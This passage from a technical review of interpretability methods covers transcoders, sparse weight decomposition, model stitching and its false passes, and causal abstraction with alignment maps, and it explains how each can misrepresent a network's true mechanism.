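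Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, attribute much of the transcoder's inaccuracy to its form. With $K$ active features, its output is a combination of only $K$ fixed vectors (apart from a constant). They propose a Mixture of Decoders, which instead selects $K$ whole matrices, called experts, from a list of $N$:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(x)\, W_n^\top z(x), \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n).$$

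Here $a(x)$ has only $K$ nonzero entries, while $z(x)$ is a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's. Storing a separate matrix for each of thousands of experts would take too much memory, so all the experts share one matrix $D$, and expert $n$ multiplies each output coordinate by the corresponding entry of $c_n$. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, the expert's matrix has the same rank as $D$.

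Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for four models with up to 3 billion parameters. The Mixture of Decoders gave a lower next-token loss than transcoders at every sparsity level they tested, with reconstruction errors up to ten times smaller. Its experts were about as good as transcoder features at picking out known topics and steering generated text.

These are real gains in accuracy, but part of the computation becomes harder to interpret. A transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, but an expert's output depends on the whole dense hidden layer. We can therefore tell from the active experts what kind of input the layer has recognised, but not fully what it does in response.

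### Low error with a different mechanism

A replacement layer that matches the original perfectly on familiar text may still behave differently on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on attention layers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the keys and queries, the vectors that determine where an attention head looks. When they kept only four dimensions of these vectors, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns like those in training. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

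The four dimensions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are enough for easy cases. Finer distinctions account for little of the variation in training, so the simplification discards them.

A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket, the model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied the simplified version would therefore overestimate how well the original handles such brackets.

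The problem also appeared in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, especially where the model had to repeat an earlier name. For one head, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always expose a difference.

Friedman and colleagues measured behaviour, whereas *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) examines mechanism, using a case in which the true mechanism is known. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. When Olah made 5% of the training inputs the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and outputs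 $p$, although the original layer computes its output for $p$ the same way as for any other input.

This happens because the sparsity penalty favours the memorised solution, which needs only one active feature at $p$, while the honest one needs three. Both give the correct output at $p$, but they respond differently to a small change. For example, if the memorising feature acts alone and computes $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$, it returns $p$ at $p$. If we then lower the first coordinate to 0.5, all three outputs drop to 0.5, whereas the original layer changes only the first.

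To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian records how much each output changes with each input, so matching it amounts to training on tiny interventions. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature. It may work less well in real models, because a transcoder can learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and because Olah expects a real layer's Jacobian to contain clutter from overlapping concepts that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

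Replacing one layer at a time limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, since the hybrid has to match the original's state after every step. Selection sort and insertion sort would fail that test because their states differ after the first step. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection because an early feature can write directly to the outputs of much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a small logical network with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about capitals, their per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer version omitted this interaction.

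### Rewriting the weights themselves

A transcoder is a new function fitted to a layer's behaviour. Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, starts from the layer's weights instead and approximates each matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse factors. Each intermediate unit then reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The standard version chooses the factors to minimise the error on a sample of the model's activations $h$:

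$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h \|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B.$$

The replacement keeps the model's nonlinear functions, so it has less room to compute its output by a different mechanism. Its error on any input is at most the length of $h$ times the size of $W - AB$. A transcoder's low average error on its training text does not imply a comparable limit.

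Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The replacements matched the next-token loss of transcoders with less than 1% as much training data, and needed fewer connections to account for the same tasks. When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a sparse model trained from scratch with over 100 times as much data.

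This narrows the gap between the two models but doesn't close it. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, a version fitted to the weights alone had a relative weight error of 0.37. The version fitted to activations predicted text better but had a larger weight error, 0.42. The extra training for GPT-2 takes this trade-off further, since it rewards good predictions rather than similarity to the original weights. An exact factorisation avoids the error, but those that Yan and colleagues tried had dense factors and needed more connections for each task.

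Weights can also be misleading when the rewriting is exact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that Anthropic researchers rewrote as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, with an error term to make the match exact. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other paths normally outweigh this connection. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and neither the useful nor the harmful connections were reliably the largest. Researchers who decompose a model's weights therefore still need interventions to find out which connections matter.

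## Stitches that succeed between models using different information

A separate surrogate works from the raw input, whereas a replacement layer receives the production model's activations. The surrogate can therefore base its answers on a different part of the input than the production model does. A stitch between the surrogate and the production model can still succeed, even with a simple, well-trained map.

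### A colour detector in front of a shape detector

Suppose each image shows a circle or a square, in red or blue, and the task is to name the shape. The front model's activation at the cut is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The end model's activation there is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and its later layers turn this number into an answer. In the stitching data, every circle is red and every square is blue.

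The identity map, $S(h) = h$, then joins the two models perfectly:

| Image | Front model (colour) | End model (shape) | End model's answer | Stitched network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | Circle | Circle |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | Square | Square |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | Square | Circle |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | Circle | Square |

Only the top two rows occur in the stitching data. On those rows the stitched network is always correct, so it scores 100% with hard labels. It also reproduces the end model's probabilities exactly, which is the target with soft labels. The mapped activations equal the end model's own, so direct matching and final feature matching have zero error. Stitching in the opposite direction works equally well, CKA is 1, and the losses that Gao and colleagues use to train bridges would all be zero.

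Testing on new images from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. Once colour and shape vary independently, all four rows are equally common, and the stitched network agrees with the end model on 50% of images, which is no better than guessing.

The stitch can succeed even if colour and shape only usually coincide. If they agree in a share $p$ of the images, and both colours and both shapes are equally common, the best direct match is $S(h) = (2p-1)h$. For any $p$ above one half, this map gives the same answers as the identity map, so the stitched network agrees with the end model on a share $p$ of the images. With $p = 0.95$, the stitching penalty is 5 percentage points. The largest penalties were about that size in the experiments from which Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks learn the same kind of representation.

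### What the pass does establish

The successful stitch in this example is evidence that $Z_B$, the end model's activations at the cut, tells us nothing about the correct label $Y$ beyond what $Z_A$, the other model's activations at the cut, already does. The conditional mutual information $I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A)$ measures this extra information. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that a stitch without loss exists exactly when this quantity is zero, provided that the end model's later layers make the best possible use of $Z_B$ and the stitching layer can be any function.

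In practice, stitching layers are limited to a narrower family, such as affine maps. If the stitching penalty is measured in cross-entropy and counted as zero when negative, it then equals the amount of "usable" information about the label that the end model gets from its own activations and that no allowed map can supply from the front model's.

In the stitching data, colour determines the label, so shape adds no information about it and $I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A) = 0$. When colour and shape vary independently, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely labels. A perfect stitch therefore shows that, on these inputs, the front model's activations contain the label information that the end model needs, but not which part of the input that information came from.

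Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, because the front model may hold information that the end model lacks. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers, and accuracy often differed considerably between the two directions. Stitching both ways is a good way to detect lost information, but it wouldn't help with the colour and shape detectors, which pass in both directions.

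### Activations that the end model never normally receives

The first evidence that stitching could mislead came from joining layers that shouldn't match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with 10 to 18 layers, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. Earlier work had joined networks at matching depths, but they tried every combination of blocks, expecting each block of the front model to fit one or two blocks of the end model.

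A block of the front model could be stitched successfully into nearly every block of the end model at the same relative depth or earlier. Activations from near the end of one network could be fed into an early layer of another, which processed them again and still gave the right answers. Stitches that used untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitching maps weren't simply solving the task by themselves.

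Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may retain more detail about the image than people assume, or at least enough for the stitching layer to pass on the class. Or the stitching layer may "hack" the end model by producing unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answers. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitching layer's output was from the end model's own activations, both for layers trained on the task and for layers trained to reproduce those activations. The output of layers trained on the task was usually further away, but by less than they had predicted, and they considered the result inconclusive.

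In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found clearer evidence of hacking. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They stitched layers within each network and between copies, and checked whether the best-matching layer was the expected one. The table gives the share of layers for which it was.

| Expected best match | Network | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | CKA |
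|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer itself | ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| The layer itself | Vision transformer | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| The same layer in another copy | ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% | 96% |
| The same layer in another copy | Vision transformer | 10% | 12% | 35% |

With task-loss matching, most layers of the transformer seemed more similar to some other layer than to themselves. This is a serious failure, because nothing is more similar to a layer than itself. The results for separate copies are harder to interpret, because corresponding layers of two networks needn't do the same job. Still, 10% is hardly better than choosing at random among the transformer's 12 layers.

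To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's usual activations from those caused by unrelated images. They then applied it to the output of the stitching layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For most pairs of layers, the detectors could distinguish the output of task-trained stitching layers from normal activations, often perfectly, although the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even in some cases where a layer was stitched to itself and the stitching layer started as the identity map, so training had moved it away from a perfect solution.

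Direct matching did much better, since the detector flagged its activations as abnormal only when accuracy was low. Balogh and Jelasity therefore prefer it as a measure of similarity. They consider task-loss matching suitable only for showing that two layers are not similar, provided that poor training didn't cause the failed match.

However, direct matching can't prevent the false pass between the colour and shape detectors, because the mapped activations in that case are exactly those the end model normally receives.

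### Colour patches, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a real version of the colour and shape example. They added coloured backgrounds to the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained some ResNet-18 classifiers on images where only the digit predicted the label, and others on images where only the colour did. For the stitching data, they used images in which each digit always had its own colour, so both cues predicted the label.

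Every front model tested could be joined to the digit classifier at all five cuts, and the hybrids were more accurate than the digit classifier alone. For example, with a front model trained only on plain patches of colour and a cut near the input, the hybrid reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the digit classifier alone.

Stitching can raise accuracy even when the model supplying the early layers does not have better representations. Bansal and colleagues inferred better representations from such a gain when early layers from a better-trained network improved a weaker one. But Smith and colleagues found gains in both directions, and the two models cannot each have better representations than the other. When they swapped the models, the digit model's early layers raised the colour-patch model's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. Stitching the digit model to itself also raised its accuracy,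 to 99.5%, so the stitching layer accounts for at least part of such gains.

The hybrids' activations did show some signs that the front models used different information. Smith and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the activations occupied just after the stitch. At two of the five cuts, this number clearly differed between a front model trained on digits and one trained on images with both cues, although both hybrids passed the stitching test.

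A colour model might let the shape of the digit through without using it, in which case the digit classifier could still be reading shape. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits altogether. They took an end model trained on greyscale digits and a front model trained on colour patches, and used only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The task was to give each colour its assigned number. The end model scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on the colours at every cut. (An untrained front model did equally well, so this pass didn't depend on anything the colour model had learned.)

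They also tried stitches with even less in common:

| Source of the activations | End model | Accuracy of the stitched network | End model on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in 1,000 clusters, with no front model | Classifier of ImageNet photographs | Below 5% at the first two cuts, 97% at the third, 100% at the last three | 76% |
| ImageNet classifier, on ten kinds of photograph | Classifier of ten birds by song | 15% at the first cut, rising to 88% at the last | 78% |
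| Greyscale digit classifier | The same classifier, with every label shifted by one | About the same as its own accuracy at later cuts, lower at early ones | 99% |

The birdsong model matched its own accuracy only at the last cut, just before the final classification layer. Without a stitching layer, it classified about 7% of the photographs correctly. The effect also occurs in models other than classifiers. An encoder trained to compress pictures of clothing, stitched to a decoder trained to reconstruct digits, produced images that looked like digits.

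Some stitches did fail. Smith and colleagues took a network trained on pictures with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, and put it in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The hybrid reached at most 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier alone.

They attribute the success to the front model's activations forming a separate cluster for each class. The stitching layer can then move each cluster to where the end model gives the wanted answer, whatever the clusters originally represented. To check this, they doubled the spread of the random clusters, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop fits this explanation but is too small to support it strongly.

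Earlier work gives the explanation more support. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched a CIFAR-10 classifier to one trained on photographs of house numbers. The last few layers were interchangeable, as long as the stitching layer was trained on the front model's task. They note that activations become more clustered towards the output, and suggest that late layers match because both networks have to sort their inputs into ten classes. Gorbett and Jana's success at only the last layer or two of language models fits this explanation, since all such models end by predicting the next token.

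Smith and colleagues' most striking results are less relevant to surrogates than they look, because they depend on hard labels. With soft labels, the target for a red patch would be whatever the greyscale digit classifier outputs for it, which is unlikely to be the number assigned to red. Likewise, the classifier with shifted labels would be wrong on nearly every image. Researchers can exclude these cases by requiring the hybrid to imitate the end model on the same inputs. That requirement doesn't exclude the coloured digits, because the end model gets the answer from the shape, the hybrid can get it from the colour, and their outputs agree.

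### Fitting the map on inputs that the front model cannot distinguish

The colour detector gives a red circle and a red square the same activation, while the shape detector treats them differently. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, base their method on pairs of this kind. Ordinary stitching measures what they call *forward compatibility*, which is whether the end model can do its job from the front model's activations. They add *backward compatibility*, which means that if the front model represents two inputs identically, the end model should also treat them alike.

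Their method needs pairs of inputs that the front model represents identically, and they generate these with a technique from Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. For an input $x$ and the early part $R_A$ of the front model, the *identically represented inputs* are all the inputs $x'$ with

$$\frac{\|R_A(x') - R_A(x)\|}{\|R_A(x)\|} \le \delta$$

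for some small $\delta$. To find one, the researchers start from an image of random pixels and use gradient descent to change the pixels until the front model's activations are nearly the same as for $x$. Athanasiadis and colleagues take 200 steps. The new image matches $x$ in whatever the front model registers at the cut, and everything else about it depends on the random start.

Nanda and colleagues used such images to show how much two networks can differ in which image changes affect their representations. They trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. CKA between the two networks' last hidden layers was 0.967. They then generated images that the first network represented identically to the originals, and fed them to the second. CKA between the second network's activations on the original and generated images was only about 0.6. It fell below 0.1 when they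 searched for images that the first network represented the same way as the originals but the second represented differently.

Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitching layer on the generated inputs and then test the hybrid on ordinary images. With soft labels, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_c f_B(x'_n)_c \log F(x'_n)_c,$$

where $f_B$ is the intact end model and $F$ the stitched network. The stitching layer receives almost the same activations as before, because $R_A(x'_n) \approx R_A(x_n)$. Only the targets change: they now come from the end model's response to $x'_n$.

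This procedure doesn't improve training with hard labels. The label stays the same and the front model's activations hardly change, so the stitching layer learns what it would have learned anyway. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore use hard-label training to check the generated inputs. If the training still works, the inputs have kept the class information that the front model's activations contained.

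In the worked example, take a red circle. Gradient descent makes the random image red, because the front model registers colour, but leaves its shape to chance. Suppose the result is a circle half the time and a square half the time, and likewise for blue images. The stitching layer then receives +1 equally often with the target +1 and the target −1:

| Map | Mean squared error on the original images | Mean squared error on the generated images |
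|---|---|---|
| Identity, $S(h) = h$ | 0 | 2 |
| Constant, $S(h) = 0$ | 1 | 1 |

A stitch trained by direct matching on the generated images therefore outputs zero for every colour instead of learning the identity map. With soft labels, the stitched network can do no better than give each shape a probability of 50%. Either way, its agreement with the end model on ordinary images falls to chance, so the false pass disappears.

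A front model that registers shape would still pass. Its generated images would have the same shape as the originals but an arbitrary colour, so the end model's response wouldn't change and the identity map would still have zero error.

### Functional latent alignment

Athanasiadis and colleagues also propose a loss, *functional latent alignment*, as a compromise between soft labels and direct matching. It compares the stitched network with the end model at the cut and at each later layer before the output.

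Let $h_B^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the intact end model's activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{h}^{(\ell)}(x)$ the activations at the same layer in the stitched network. At the cut, layer $j$, the second of these is just the output of the stitching layer. For an end model with $k$ layers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FuLA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_{\ell=j}^{k-1} C_\ell\, \frac{\big\|\hat{h}^{(\ell)}(x_n) - h_B^{(\ell)}(x_n)\big\|}{\big\|h_B^{(\ell)}(x_n)\big\|}.$$

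The weights $C_\ell$ add up to 1 and are normally equal. The division puts all layers on the same scale, as in the bridges' NMSE loss.

A difference at the cut that disappears in the next layer now counts only once, so it matters less than under direct matching. If the stitched network reaches the right answer through abnormal intermediate activations, the loss penalises them at every layer where they differ from the end model's. Mai and colleagues' final feature matching is similar but compares only the last layer.

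Like soft labels and direct matching, functional latent alignment can remove the false pass only if it uses the generated inputs. On the original images of circles and squares, the stitched network and the end model have the same activations at every layer from the cut onwards, so the alignment loss is zero too.

### Results on image classifiers

In their main experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues kept one end model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and stitched four front models to it. The front models were the same network, a copy trained from a different random start, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on images with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class. The last network is barely better than chance on normal CIFAR-10 images, so it must rely almost entirely on the pixel.

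The researchers compared the full probabilities of the stitched network and the end model for each image. With ordinary stitching, every loss gave high agreement at deep layers, even for the pixel-trained network. This result, from outside the worked example, confirms that the problem isn't limited to hard labels. With the generated inputs, the pixel-trained network's agreement quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement also fell more steeply the more the front model's training differed from the end model's. As expected, hard labels still gave a false pass.

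A stitching layer can also learn a cue that neither model has learned. To test for this, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a classifier of ten kinds of ImageNet photograph to the CIFAR-10 classifier and added pixel patterns that revealed the class, but only in the stitching data. They then measured how much agreement dropped when they swapped the patterns between classes. With ordinary stitching, the hybrid relied on the patterns under every loss. The generated inputs greatly reduced this reliance for every loss except hard labels, often almost to zero, though some remained with soft labels.

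The method also changes an earlier conclusion about adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. A network trained to resist them is called robust. In their 2023 paper, Balogh and Jelasity stitched robust and ordinary networks together and found them compatible at every layer, as measured by accuracy on normal images. The stitched networks generally lost accuracy on adversarial examples, except when the front model was robust and the cut was near the output. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two kinds of network are similar in one respect and different in another.

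Using the generated inputs, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that robust and ordinary networks differ even on normal images. Two robust networks agreed much better than any other combination. This fits Nanda and colleagues' results, where the similarity between responses to original and generated images was about 0.94 for two robust networks and 0.6 for two ordinary ones. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022) had already claimed that robust networks converge, but *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) objects that much of its evidence came from CKA and that it focused on activations rather than predictions. The new stitching experiments avoid both problems by measuring agreement in outputs.

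Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they can only check whether their method's scores match reasonable expectations, such as that a pixel detector should differ from an object classifier. They tested it only on image classifiers.

The method can also wrongly fail a network. On ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, stitching a larger vision transformer to itself with soft labels didn't recover the identity map, even though that map was a perfect solution. No loss was best on every network. Direct matching best prevented the small transformer from using unfamiliar cues, while soft labels gave the highest agreement between transformers but allowed more use of such cues.

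A more basic problem is that the generated images start as noise and may not resemble any input the networks will receive in practice. Nanda and colleagues' ordinary networks differed only in their random initialization, yet they responded differently to a large share of such images. A failed test therefore indicates that two models differ, but possibly only on inputs that never occur.

A stitch can succeed even when the front model goes on to use only some of the information in its activations at the cut, because the method tests what those activations contain. If they still encode both colour and shape, the generated images keep both and the stitch succeeds, though the model's later layers might use only colour. This mismatch is most likely for cuts near the input, where networks have discarded little information.

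### Surrogates and language models

A surrogate can produce a false pass in the same way. Suppose the task is to close a string in Python code, and the production model tracks the quotation mark that opened the string, while the surrogate tracks the most recent quotation mark. In strings with no other quotation marks, the two are the same, and any of the usual stitching losses could be zero. In the unfinished string `"it's late`, the opening mark is double and the most recent one is single, so the models would close it differently.

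Anyone who suspects this difference can include such strings in the stitching data. This is the most direct remedy for a false pass, and it needs no new method. Generated inputs have the advantage of varying everything the front model does not use, including cues that nobody has thought of.

The test can find different problems depending on which model supplies the front. With the surrogate in front, the generated inputs change whatever the surrogate ignores, so a failure suggests that the production model uses something the surrogate has dropped. With the production model in front, a failure suggests that the surrogate responds to something the production model ignores. Both tests are worth running, but the one with the surrogate in front seems more important for sparse surrogates, because sparse training encourages them to drop details.

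False passes are probably harder to get when the task is to predict the next token of arbitrary text than when it is to choose among ten classes. Almudévar and Ortega prove, under some conditions, that two models that stitch perfectly on a detailed task also do so on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. In their tests, image classifiers trained on 100 classes stitched better when the task was only to name which of 20 broader groups an image belonged to. Predicting the next token is a very detailed task because a language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that even between models of the same family, linear maps don't recover the end model's full performance.

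This protection largely disappears if researchers validate a surrogate on one narrow behaviour. Choosing between a single and a double quotation mark, for example, is a task with two classes, like naming a circle or a square. Gao and colleagues have narrow tasks in mind for frontier models, and these are the tasks where two different cues are most likely to coincide throughout the data.

No published work seems to have used identically represented inputs to stitch language models or to validate an interpretable surrogate of any kind. One obstacle with language models is that text consists of discrete tokens, so gradient descent can't adjust it gradually as it does pixels. Researchers could adjust the token embeddings instead, though the result might not correspond to any real text. They could also search a large collection of text for passages that give nearly the same activations at the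 cut.

Another obstacle is that the residual stream starts from the token embeddings, so at an early cut there may be no other text that produces nearly the same activations. The only input with matching activations would then be the original, and the test would be no stricter than ordinary stitching.

With a sparse surrogate, researchers might avoid this by matching only the activations in the circuit for the behaviour in question. In the quotation example, they would find strings on which the surrogate's circuit has the same activations but everything else differs, and check whether the production model still closes them the same way. They could also easily add such inputs to the bridges' training data without changing the losses.

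## How much a flexible map can prove by itself

A flexible enough map between the models can produce a false pass even without a shortcut in the data. Lenc and Vedaldi pointed out that such a map could recover the input and rerun the end model's early layers on it. Researchers studying causal abstraction have since proved a theorem that formalizes this concern, and have measured how flexible a map must be before it fits almost anything. They match networks to short algorithms, not to surrogate networks, but most of their lessons apply to stitching.

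### Swapping one variable between two runs

An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. The alignment map specifies which parts of the activations represent which variables. Usually it is an invertible function $\phi$ that turns a layer's activations $h$ into a list $\phi(h)$ of the same length. Researchers divide this list into one block per variable and a remainder that represents no variable.

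An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source, to test a block. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the variable's block from the source run into the base run, translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and runs the later layers. The same swap in the algorithm gives the expected answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives that answer.

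Take the task $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which asks whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The obvious algorithm is the logical device described earlier, which compares $B_1$ (whether the first pair is equal) with $B_2$ (whether the second pair is). A tiny network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has the neurons

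$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

and the network answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 = h_3 + h_4$. Here $\phi$ can be the identity, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the block for $B_1$.

| Run | Input | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 1 0 1 | equal | unequal | 0 0 0 1 | no |
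| Source | 1 0 0 0 | unequal | equal | 1 0 0 0 | no |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | 1 1 0 1 | unequal | unequal | 1 0 0 1 | yes |

The algorithm also outputs "yes" after the swap, so this interchange succeeds. Both ordinary runs output "no", so the network could not have passed by copying the final answer from either run.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $\phi$ by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, it uses the algorithm to compute the right answer after each swap, then adjusts $\phi$ until the frozen network gives those answers. In the standard version $\phi$ is orthogonal, so it can only rotate and reflect the activations. That restriction makes sense under the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces, such as single directions. Geiger and colleagues describe a network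 trained on the equality task in which no groups of neurons matched $B_1$ and $B_2$ directly, but a rotation revealed them.

The hypothesis doesn't hold for every network. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a different order of magnitude. An orthogonal map would miss variables encoded this way, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps.

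### Any algorithm fits if the map is free enough

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
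- At every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds $\phi$ in two steps. The first maps every activation vector that an input can cause to a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the vector on its own. This is possible because there are countably many such vectors and uncountably many real numbers. Each entry of $\phi(h)$ then identifies the input, so the value of any variable in any algorithm can be read from any one entry.

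Copying one entry from a source run into a base run creates a mixed list that no single input produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined freely on it. The mixed list identifies both inputs and therefore determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The proof defines $\phi^{-1}$ to return activations from which the network gives that answer. By continuity, each answer has uncountably many such activations, so there are enough to give every mixed list different ones.

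$\phi$ is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every possible swap. The table already determines the answer, so the network only has to read it out. The construction doesn't depend on how the network solves the task.

The second assumption is easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights keeps all the information about its input with probability 1. The last assumption is needed because an invertible map changes nothing without a swap, so a network that gives wrong answers would still give them. But IIA is measured only on runs with a swap, so a flexible map can still score well on a network that can't do the task.

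### Trained maps on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this with the equality task, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared orthogonal maps with reversible residual networks, deep networks that can be inverted exactly. With orthogonal maps, the match to the two-equality algorithm was good in the first layers and much worse in the third. With reversible networks as maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map, and someone who used only orthogonal maps would naturally conclude that the network had finished using $B_1$ and $B_2$ by the third layer.

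On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA. But for an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. When trained on only 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million, a reversible network did reach over 99% for this algorithm on those same swaps, because it had memorised them.

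The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a mango to", which they should continue with "Ana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task. Reversible networks nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all sizes, and somewhat less accurately with the smaller trained models.

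Snapshots of the largest model during training are more encouraging. The model started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every snapshot, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The score of a very flexible map was therefore almost uninformative about the model, but one could learn a good deal from how simple a map could be and still score well. However, even orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

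### Does the theorem matter in practice?

One reply is that the theorem only establishes that a map exists, and a lookup table over all pairs of inputs is useless if it has to be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues concede this, and one of their experiments supports it. When the people named in the test sentences never appeared in the training sentences, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so the perfect scores on untrained models had apparently depended on the names. On the trained model, reversible networks still scored perfectly and orthogonal maps did fairly well.

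This reply has limits, because an ordinary random split into training and test data would not have exposed the maps that scored so well on untrained models. Those maps generalised to new sentences as long as the names were familiar. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but that seems true only of the algorithm that copies $x_1$.

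Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's lookup table is highly nonlinear, so it isn't a problem for someone who has good reason to think that the relevant concepts are encoded linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also be used to find variables that aren't in the model. The paper considers an absurd algorithm in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

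A two-neuron example shows how a rotation alone can make this algorithm appear to work. Let $g$ be −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and suppose that no later layer uses it. Let the network output "are" when $n$ is positive and "is" when $n$ is negative. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new variable measures $g + n$, up to a constant factor. This sum is −3 for the man and +1 for the woman. Copying the new variable from the woman's run into the man's therefore adds 4 to $g + n$. The rotated axis lies halfway between the old ones, so $g$ and $n$ each rise by 2. The man's activations move from (−2, −1) to (0, +1), and the network outputs "The man are".

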